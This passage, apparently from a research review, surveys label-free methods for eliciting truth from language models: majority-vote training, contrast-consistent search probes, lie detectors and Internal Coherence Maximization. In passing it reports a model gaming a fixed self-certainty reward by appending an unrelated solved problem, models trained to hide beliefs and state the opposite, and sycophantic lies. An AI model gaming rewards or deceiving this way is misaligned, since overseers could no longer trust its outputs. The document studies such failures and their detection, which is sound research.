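The same study trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with an entropy reward. Its main answer changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, on only three. On the others, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong.

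Some of a model's abilities may survive a collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained on votes often kept their reasoning largely intact but inserted a wrong but consistent answer at the end. Their scores on other tasks hardly changed. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes a remedy that fits this pattern, applying the training signal to the reasoning but not to the words of the final answer.

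Shafayat and colleagues tried three other remedies, each of which delayed or avoided the collapse. They stopped training early, using known answers to 1% of the problems to find when performance peaked. They trained only on the third of the problems that were easiest for the model. They could select these without labels, by how strongly the model's answers agreed. They also used the original model's votes as fixed labels throughout training.

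Freezing the reward had the opposite effect for Zhao and colleagues. When a fixed copy of the model measured self-certainty, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to add an unrelated, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. The results probably differ because a fixed vote sets one rewarded answer per problem, while a fixed confidence score applies to any text, so the model can search for text that scores well. Fixed votes prevent the "5" strategy, but the model still learns the original model's mistakes.

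### Do the results depend on Qwen and on mathematics?

Most of these experiments used Qwen models. These are a poor test case because, as Wilson and colleagues note, they improve even with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness. But Zuo and colleagues also found gains with Llama and Mistral models, though mostly smaller ones, and Zhao and colleagues report that self-certainty worked with Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2.

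Results are worse with longer training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a specialised mathematics model, remained stable when trained on mathematics problems with votes as the reward. When the reward was self-certainty, even that model collapsed after about 200 steps. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed under both rewards on science questions.

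Mathematics also suits voting because a program can easily check whether two numbers match. It is harder to decide whether two paragraphs about the health effects of aspartame give the same answer. Some methods group answers by meaning, but this extra step can introduce errors.

More importantly, mathematical mistakes usually vary. When the same mistake recurs, *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the majority may reflect a systematic bias, and that voting discards any correct answers in the minority. Its method uses the whole distribution of answers, which may preserve correct minority answers but cannot show that they are correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers before the vote. This can overturn a common false answer because a tool can supply evidence that doesn't come from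 the model. No similar tool exists for most popular misconceptions, except perhaps a search of reliable sources.

Developers also have no general way to know in advance when majority votes will be reliable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the lack of a formal framework for predicting this as an obstacle to designing methods that train on these votes.

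### Questions the model writes itself

Some methods also don't need people to supply the questions. One model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, learns from the majority vote among its own answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes several versions. R-Zero rewards the proposer most when the solver is about 50% confident, and penalizes repetition. SQLM rewards problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. SeRL filters the proposer's problems with simple rules instead of rewarding the proposer.

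These rewards make sense for teaching, because a solver learns little from problems it always or never solves. But they select problems on which the vote is less reliable. On a yes/no question that the solver gets right 55% of the time, the majority of nine answers is correct only 62% of the time, compared with 90% if the solver is right 70% of the time. At 50%, the vote is no better than a coin toss. The majority answer is more reliable on problems with many possible wrong answers, where an answer that gets half of the votes may be far ahead of any other.

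As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder problems to keep it at 50%, so the accuracy of the pseudo-labels may stay the same or fall from round to round. On a fixed set of questions, by contrast, better answers can improve the labels for a time. On AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues' labels started at 37% accuracy and rarely went above 50%. Self-written problems also have no answer key, so developers would need an outside check to notice if the labels got worse.

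A proposer of this kind would also tend to avoid questions about the model's most consistent misconceptions. If the solver always repeats the superstition about mirrors, a question about it brings the proposer little reward, so training would neither directly strengthen the superstition nor correct it.

Absolute Zero, a method for programming, avoids weak labels. The model writes its own problems, but the method checks the answers by running code instead of relying on the model's judgment.

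### Agreement across contexts

Repeating the same question is a fairly weak test of whether a model has good grounds for its answer. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) also vary the context by adding a sentence before the question that is on the same topic but doesn't reveal the answer. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release an EP during any year of their career. The model answers 30 times with the original prompt and 30 times with such additions. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

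The table shows how often a correct answer received a higher score than an incorrect one, averaged over 16 models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | C3 | Agreement on the same prompt | Confidence stated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 92% | 86% | 53% |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 87% | 86% | 50% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 85% | 81% | 53% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 82% | 79% | 49% |
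| CommonsenseQA | 72% | 64% | 54% |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 60% | 58% | 50% |

Both kinds of agreement were much more informative than asking the models how confident they were. C3 was better than simple agreement on every test, though usually by only a few points. Its clearest advantage was on SimpleQA, where the models were mostly wrong but often gave the same answer repeatedly. There, the average gap between a model's score and its accuracy was 39 points for simple agreement and 17 for C3.

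One weakness of C3 is that it measures whether the answers shift, not whether they agree. A model that guesses evenly among four options in both conditions would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model "can be consistent and still wrong". They used C3 only to evaluate models. If it were used as a training reward, a model could satisfy it by ignoring its context or answering "5" to everything.

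### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A developer could also compare answers from several models, hoping that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong on 30% of a set of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 34% of the questions and wrong on about 3%, so when they agree, they are right 93% of the time. If they are all wrong on the same questions, they always agree and are right only 70% of the time.

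Wu and colleagues found some signs of shared errors. They averaged the results of their 16 models for each question and looked for questions with low accuracy but high C3. The statistics test had a significant cluster of these, which they attribute to misconceptions the models may share. This evidence is indirect, because low average accuracy does not show that the models chose the same wrong answer. The cut-offs were medians, so "high" and "low" are relative to the other questions.

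Zhou's experiment is more direct evidence. Just over half of a trained model's wrong answers fooled judges from three model families at once. The training had selected those answers for being convincing, so ordinary mistakes would probably fool such a panel less often. But if the mistake is a common misconception, the models may all have learned it from much the same text.

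## Can truth be found inside a model by its logical structure?

Every method so far takes its signal from the model's answers, and a misconception can dominate all of those answers. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for truth in the model's activations instead. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the logical rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false. A model's activations reflect many features of a text, such as its language, topic and tone. The researchers expected few features other than truth to follow this rule, so a search for one that does might find the truth without labels.

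### How the search works

CCS has four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, in which exactly one text is true.
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.
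4. Train a probe to turn each result into a probability that the text is true.

The third step, normalisation, removes the most obvious difference between the two texts, which is that they end in different words. Suppose one number in the activations is 3 higher if a text ends in "Yes", and is also 1 higher if the text is true and 1 lower if it is false.

| Question | "Yes" text | "No" text | "Yes" text, normalised | "No" text, normalised |
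|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The averages are 3 and 0, and subtracting them leaves only the part that depends on truth. This works only if the questions have a mix of yes and no answers. If the answer to every question were yes, the averages would be 4 and −1, and subtracting them would also remove the part that depends on truth. Burns and colleagues used equal numbers of each answer.

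The probe is a linear formula:

p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here φ is the list of normalised activations, θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers often call a "truth direction". Training changes only θ and b.

Let p⁺ be the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

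consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if the probe assigns either text a probability of 0. To answer the question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability of "Yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Estimate for "Yes" |
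|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

CCS needs both losses because a probe could get a perfect score on the consistency loss alone by giving every text 0.5, or on the confidence loss alone by calling every text false.

The first two rows show a more serious problem. Exchanging the probabilities reverses the answer from yes to no without changing the loss. CCS can therefore sort texts into two groups but cannot identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities and kept the more accurate one, which requires knowing the correct answers. Choosing this way also gives the method a slight advantage, since even random guesses on 400 questions would score about 52% on average.

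They also describe a way to work out which group is true without being told. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. Whichever group the probe puts the combined statement in must then be the false one. They claim only that this should work in principle, provided the model can handle combined statements.

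### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten collections of questions, about subjects such as whether a review is positive or how a story ends. They compared CCS with each model's ordinary answers, which they calibrated by moving the threshold until half the answers fell on each side. They also trained a supervised probe on the correct labels, as an upper limit. Their averages exclude T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten collections.

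| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated answers | 64.3% | 76.3% | 56.0% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| CCS | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Supervised probe | 79.8% | 86.1% | 78.1% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

CCS was more accurate than the models' own answers on average, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. But much of the advantage comes from T5, and without that model the average gain is just under 2 points. Calibrating the ordinary answers by moving a threshold had already raised their accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, which is about as much as CCS added. The supervised probe shows that CCS missed a good deal of the information in the activations.

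In another test, the researchers put absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have given false answers while its activations still reflected the truth.

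There are two reasons for caution. When Burns and colleagues put correct answers in the opening text, the results were similar, so the model may have been responding to the odd format rather than the falsehoods. The result also depended on which part of the model the activations came from. UnifiedQA has one part that reads the text and another that produces the answer, and with activations from the second part, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

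A test on a version of DeBERTa that had learned only to fill in missing words better demonstrates that CCS does more than copy a model's answers. The researchers set up a task in which the model's outputs should reveal little about whether an Amazon review was positive. The outputs were right 72% of the time, while CCS was right 94% of the time.

These results were encouraging, but as in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, the questions were so easy for people that the results could not separate the truth from what people would say.

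### Any yes/no feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the logical rule does not single out truth. Take any feature that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Their first theorem states that some probe reports exactly this feature and has the lowest possible CCS loss. The proof takes only a few lines:

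1. Let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number.
2. Define a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.
3. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
4. Either h or 1 − h is 0, so the smaller of the two is 0, and so is the confidence loss.
5. The estimate for "Yes" is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

The probe therefore answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "No" to all others, with a total loss of 0. The same proof works for any choice of feature.

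A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any desired set of answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. In the worked pair, one can swap 0.9 and 0.2 on some questions and not on others, and each swap reverses an answer while leaving the loss at 0.05. Farquhar and colleagues' proof instead replaces each probability p with 1 − p. For this they had to correct the confidence loss, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1.

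The theorems show that these probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A linear probe can only detect a feature that the activations represent along some direction, and many models probably have no direction for whether the number of letters is even. But if the activations represent several features this way, the loss does not favour truth over the others. Which feature the probe finds then depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and it tends to be the most prominent one.

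### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds when another feature is prominent. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, adding "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. They then trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

With the ordinary prompts, the probes identified the sentiment of the reviews well. With the extra words, their accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some of them perfectly. A supervised probe could identify the sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

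This is puzzling because the extra word appears in both texts of a pair, so it should make no difference between them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests that models also represent combinations of features. For example, one number in the activations might be 1 if a text has exactly one of two features, the label "positive" and the word "Banana", and 0 if it has both or neither. This combination is called an XOR.

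| Extra word | Text labelled "positive" | Text labelled "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Shed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average is 0.5 for both kinds of text, so subtracting it leaves the differences unchanged. A probe can get a low loss from this number by tracking which word was added, regardless of the review's content.

It would be hard to rule out all such combinations, because truth is one of them. A text in this experiment is true if its label matches the review, so its truth depends on both. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* makes the same point about contrast pairs in general.

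Real questions rarely end with the name of a random fruit, so Farquhar and colleagues next used a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, and gave her opinion, chosen at random, on whether the review was positive. The probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5 showed the same pattern. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect.

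This is close to the most important failure, a probe that tracks what someone believes. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only have detected whether the label at the end of the text matched the word in Alice's opinion, without any representation of Alice as a person with beliefs.

A third experiment made this explanation less likely by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. Chinchilla had to choose the topic of a text from two options. The prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the text was about a company, along with an explanation that she avoided the word "company" because she opposed capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. They did well on other topics, so they had not simply failed at the task.

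The evidence here is weaker than in the first two experiments. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic, and so did CCS on the instruction-following version of T5. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models and found high accuracy throughout.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the general problem to remain even with more logical rules in the loss. Further rules might exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but a person's beliefs can follow much the same logic as the truth. Representing what different groups believe, including their superstitions, also helps a model predict text from the internet. Researchers would call a probe that picked up such a feature a human simulator.

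### Why a simpler method does nearly as well

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard statistical method for finding the direction along which data vary most. Here, it is applied to the differences between the normalised "Yes" and "No" activations for each question. Questions on one side of zero along that direction get one answer, and those on the other side get the other. The method uses no probabilities and no rule about negation.

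In Burns and colleagues' tests, PCA was right 70.1% of the time and CCS 71.2%, though PCA did better on RoBERTa. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than one would expect from their accuracy. Two methods that are right 71% and 70% of the time should agree on about 59% of questions if their errors are unrelated. Some extra agreement is natural because the same questions may be difficult for both, but the similarity suggests that they often find much the same feature.

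Laurito and colleagues explain why. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" activations along a certain direction. Normalisation makes the average of each zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large if the activations lie far from zero, which allows a probe to be confident. The last term increases the variance if X and Y have opposite signs, which is what consistency requires. So a direction with high variance, which PCA looks for, also tends to have a low CCS loss.

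For example, suppose X is 2 and Y is −2. A probe that only applies σ to these numbers gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, for a loss of 0.01. If X is 0.2 and Y is −0.2, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 and the loss is 0.20. A probe could compensate for the fainter direction with larger weights, but training will usually reach a low loss sooner along the more prominent one.

The logical rule therefore seems to add little to what the contrast pairs already provide. The pairs help because their two texts are nearly identical, so most features cancel out in the comparison. CCS and PCA will both find truth if it is the most prominent difference that remains, but both are likely to go wrong if something else is. So a low CCS loss is poor evidence that a probe has found the truth, and agreement with PCA adds little.

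### Removing distracting features

If prominent features distract the probe, researchers can try removing them before training. Laurito and colleagues do this with a method called cluster normalisation. They first average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which removes the difference between the true and false texts but keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana". They then use a clustering program to group similar averages, and normalise each group separately.

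In the XOR example, the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs would form two groups. Within the "Banana" group, every text labelled "positive" has the value 0 and every text labelled "negative" has the value 1. Subtracting each label's average within the group leaves 0 everywhere. The same happens in the "Shed" group, so a probe can no longer use this value to tell the words apart.

The table shows the accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B, an open language model.

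| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The repair works well against random words, and for CCS it also works against Alice's opinion. Before the repair, most CCS probes performed close to chance when the prompt included her opinion, but only a few had learned to predict her opinion. Laurito and colleagues found a stronger effect in other models, but it was still weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

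Cluster normalisation does not help when the whole prompt changes. Farquhar and colleagues had found that probes trained on Chinchilla with TruthfulQA were more accurate when the prompt asked the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on CommonClaim, a collection of true and false claims that includes many misconceptions. CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt, 73% with the instructions and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith. Cluster normalisation changed none of these figures by more than one percentage point.

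The supervised probe scored 81% with each of the three prompts. So even with the plain prompt, the activations contained the information needed to recognise many of the false claims, but that information was less prominent and CCS often missed it. Its presence is encouraging, but on misconceptions an unsupervised probe may need a good prompt, just as the model's answers do.

### Why probes and answers disagree

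When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows the truth and is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that there are usually more ordinary explanations. They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- **Confabulation:** the model gives a confident answer although the probe indicates uncertainty.
- **Deception:** the answer and the probe are both confident, but they contradict each other.
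- **Heterogeneity:** the answers are more accurate on some questions and the probe on others.

The probe often did better because it gave more sensible probabilities on uncertain questions, rather than because it was confidently right more often. Suppose a model gives a false claim a 55% chance of being true and the probe gives it 45%. The probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, but neither figure suggests that the model knows the truth. CCS's average gain of 4 points could include many cases like this.

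In some of Liu and colleagues' tests, the probe and the model's own answers did well on different questions, and combining them was more accurate than using either alone. This suggests treating a probe as a second opinion, because the model's answers would add nothing if the probe always revealed what the model really believes.

### Do truth directions carry over to other questions?

A truth direction would be most useful if it carried over from questions people can check to questions they cannot. Burns and colleagues reported good transfer between their collections. For example, CCS probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same collection.

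In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and an earlier supervised probe on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". Probes trained on plain statements did not work on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They also argue on conceptual grounds that the approach is unlikely to succeed, because other features can satisfy the same rules as truth. They don't conclude that language models have no beliefs, and they think the popular arguments for that view are mistaken.

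Later work suggests that the problem with negation lies partly in the models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained supervised probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. A probe only had to do better than guessing to count as a success. The probes failed on all six topics with the two smallest Llama-2 models. They succeeded on four topics with medium-sized models, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with its instruction-tuned version.

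Results also depend on which layer of the model researchers examine. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But on negated facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 labelled nearly all the true statements false and the false ones true. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. It may occur because the early layers register whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, and the model takes the word "not" into account only later.

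Some failures look worse than they are because of the wording of the test. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a simple classifier that uses only the words of a statement. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the classifier got every answer wrong on statements that one number is smaller. Presumably it had learned that statements beginning with a large number tend to be true. Probes on two Llama-2 models were right 7% and 55% of the time on the same test. The second score is barely better than guessing, but far above the classifier's 0%.

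Transfer between different tasks has been less reliable than transfer across negation, which is a fairly small change. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that supervised probes generally failed on new tasks, and worked only where the two tasks' truth directions were similar. For most pairs of tasks, the cosine similarity between the directions was below 0.5. The method in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) did better than guessing on new collections, but usually worse than the same method with 30 labelled examples from the new collection. A few reliable labels from the new collection may therefore help more than a lot of training on other data.

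Other results are more hopeful. Bao and colleagues' probes, trained on simple statements, also helped to pick out correct answers to trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B's answers were correct 55% of the time. The probe accepted 80% of them, and 64% of those were correct, which implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. But the researchers caution that their probes probably capture a mixture of facts and widely accepted beliefs.

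*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) may explain some of the conflicting results. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so the model seems to have some directions that track truth generally and others that do so only in certain situations. Base models represented sycophantic lies more like other falsehoods, and post-training moved the two apart. A probe trained on simple facts could therefore miss a chatbot's false agreement with a user, even if it would have worked better on the base model.

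These transfer studies mostly used labelled examples, which should make the task easier than it is for CCS. A method without labels has to find a direction that works broadly and avoid the more prominent features.

Role-play can make even supervised probes unreliable, much as Alice did with CCS. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to separate true from false answers given by the same character.

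The difficulty remains in larger models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the model to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy when true and false answers were weighted equally, partly because Cooney had selected models whose hidden beliefs showed up in that reasoning.

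## Can a model label its own training data correctly?

A CCS probe can provide a separate check on a model's answers, but it doesn't change the model. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) instead fine-tunes the model on its own true/false labels. The resulting classifier could serve as the judge in Greenblatt's scheme.

Features other than truth can satisfy the logical rule in CCS, so Wen and colleagues also required that the model be able to predict each label from all the others.

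### Scoring a set of labels

Base models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If a prompt contains several statements, each followed by "True" or "False", the model tends to continue the pattern when it reaches a new statement. ICM uses this ability to score a set of labels. It hides one label, puts all the other labelled statements in the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

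P = Σ ln p(label | its statement and all the other labelled statements)

This sum is the "mutual predictability" of the labels. It is zero if the model can predict every label with certainty, and negative otherwise. One easy way to get a high value is to give every statement the same label, since a long run of "True" is easy to continue. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty, I, which counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other:

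U = αP − I

Here α sets the weight of mutual predictability, and Wen and colleagues start with α = 50. Their logical rules are simple. For example, two solutions to a math problem cannot both be true if their final answers differ, and "response A is better than B" cannot be true if "response B is better than A" is true.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four statements about lying and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. The version below uses comparisons and made-up probabilities:

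1. Admitting a mistake is better than lying about it.
2. Lying about a mistake is better than admitting it.
3. Fixing faulty code is better than deleting the unit test it fails.
4. Deleting a unit test is better than fixing the code that fails it.

| Labels for 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 90% | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
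| False, True, False, True | 70% | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, False, False, True | 40% | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 95% | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the first set all reflect one idea, that honesty is better, so each label helps the model predict the others. The third set satisfies the logical rules just as well, but it favours honesty about mistakes and also favours cheating on tests, so its labels are hard to predict from one another. The consistency rule in CCS could not distinguish between these two sets.

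The second set also follows a single idea, favouring dishonesty throughout. It scores lower here because I assumed the model has a modest tendency to call honest statements "True".

ICM has some help here that CCS lacks, because a language model already associates the words "True" and "False" with some claims more than others.

The last row labels everything true, which breaks both logical rules. I is 4 because the formula counts each conflicting pair twice. With α at 50, this penalty is too small to stop the contradictory labels from getting the best score. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem in practice. Maximising U still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

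Mutual predictability has a subtler weakness, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps to explain. The paper likens it to a substitute for the joint probability of all the labels that takes less compute to calculate. The two measures can differ when false claims support each other. Suppose a model gives a 9% chance that two superstitions are both true, 89% that both are false, and 1% to each mixed case. "Both false" is then about ten times as probable as "both true". Mutual predictability instead multiplies the probability of each label given the other. If one superstition is labelled true, the model gives the other a 90% chance of being true, so "both true" scores 0.81. "Both false" scores 0.98, so the advantage of the correct labels shrinks from a factor of ten to a factor of 1.2. According to the paper, the two measures roughly agree once additional labels give the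 model little new information.

### The search

With 1,000 statements there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to compare. ICM instead uses a method based on simulated annealing, a kind of search that sometimes accepts a worse result so that it doesn't get stuck:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. Pick another statement, favouring those with a logical connection to statements already in the set. The search can also return to a statement it has already labelled.
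3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable, given the rest of the set.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the conflicting pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the new set if U has risen. If U has fallen, accept it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search.

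The search makes repairs before comparing scores because a correct new label may contradict several wrong ones, and the search would often reject such a label if it compared scores first. The number of starting labels also matters. The search often got stuck when Wen and colleagues started with random labels for every statement, and the model had too little information about the task when they started with none.

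Under the formula, adding a label that the model predicts with 90% probability lowers U by 5.3, unless the label also makes other labels easier to predict. The search accepts such a drop 59% of the time at the start, when T is 10, but less than 2% of the time by the thousandth step, when T is about 1.3. If α were 20 instead of 50, the search would still accept the label 19% of the time at that step. This fits Wen and colleagues' remark that a large α can make the search reject too many labels, which led them to lower α to 20 or 30 in some cases.

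### Results against ground-truth labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks, each with 2,000 to 2,600 training examples. On GSM8K, the model had to judge whether a solution was correct, including its intermediate steps. On TruthfulQA, it had to judge proposed answers to questions about misconceptions. On Alpaca, a collection of chatbot responses, it had to judge which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. The table gives the accuracy after fine-tuning.

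| Task | Base model | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0% | 78.1% (ground truth) |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 92.0% (ground truth) |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 70B | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |

Without examples or training, the same models scored about 48%, 60% and 50%, so ICM closed nearly all of the gap on the first two tasks. On Alpaca, ICM did better than human labels, but the human labels were unusually noisy. Each training label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four people.

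The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to misconceptions. At face value, it means a base model can recognise most misconceptions as false without anyone pointing them out. Model size seems to matter, since ICM did moderately worse than ground-truth labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. ICM also produced the labels in the experiment on guessing a blogger's gender.

Wen and colleagues write that they were at first "very skeptical" of results so close to those from training with real labels. They repeated the experiment on different datasets, ran it on a file with the labels removed, and had a team member replicate it with separate code. These checks were sensible but could miss information about the labels that reached the search another way, such as through the logical rules.

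### Which parts of ICM matter?

Wen and colleagues tested whether any labels of similar accuracy would work as well as ICM's, as they would if a model just tolerated some wrong labels. They changed some of the correct labels at random until the set was as accurate as ICM's. Llama did substantially better on every task with the ICM labels in its prompt.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found the same thing in survey data. It used ICM to predict how people in a given country or political group would answer, and compared ICM's labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones. The coherent labels led to answers about eight percentage points more accurate on two collections of opinion surveys. Feng also worked on the original ICM paper, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

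These results seem to conflict with the majority voting experiments, where random errors did less harm than systematic ones. The explanation may be that ICM's errors mostly fall on statements the model would misjudge anyway, so training on them changes little. Random errors also fall on statements the model could have judged correctly, and they make the pattern in the prompt harder to follow. If so, coherent errors do little additional damage on these tasks, but the comparison gives no reason to expect ICM to correct them.

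When all eight of the search's starting labels were wrong, the 8-billion-parameter Llama became only moderately less accurate on TruthfulQA, because later steps could correct the early mistakes.

Removing the logical rules made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, but on Alpaca it almost always made the search give every statement the same label. Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability was the most important part of ICM, and that the rules mainly prevented this kind of failure.

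Others soon questioned that conclusion. In a reply to Wen and colleagues' forum post, one researcher reported that a version of mutual predictability for probes was nearly as accurate as supervised probes. He later added that follow-up work had made him "more skeptical" that mutual predictability explained the result, because CCS performed about as well in the same setting. Another commenter, who was replicating ICM, thought the logical rules and words such as "truthfulness" in the task description mattered much more.

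### A preference the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a test that ICM should fail. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the poems or the instructions indicated that mentioning the sun made a poem better.

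The test confirms that ICM cannot find a concept that isn't salient to the model, but no method could have found this one without further information. It therefore provides little evidence about harder cases, in which the model can represent the right concept but another is more salient. The search would still have labeled the poems, perhaps by rhyme or style, and a high score would not have shown that the labels were wrong.

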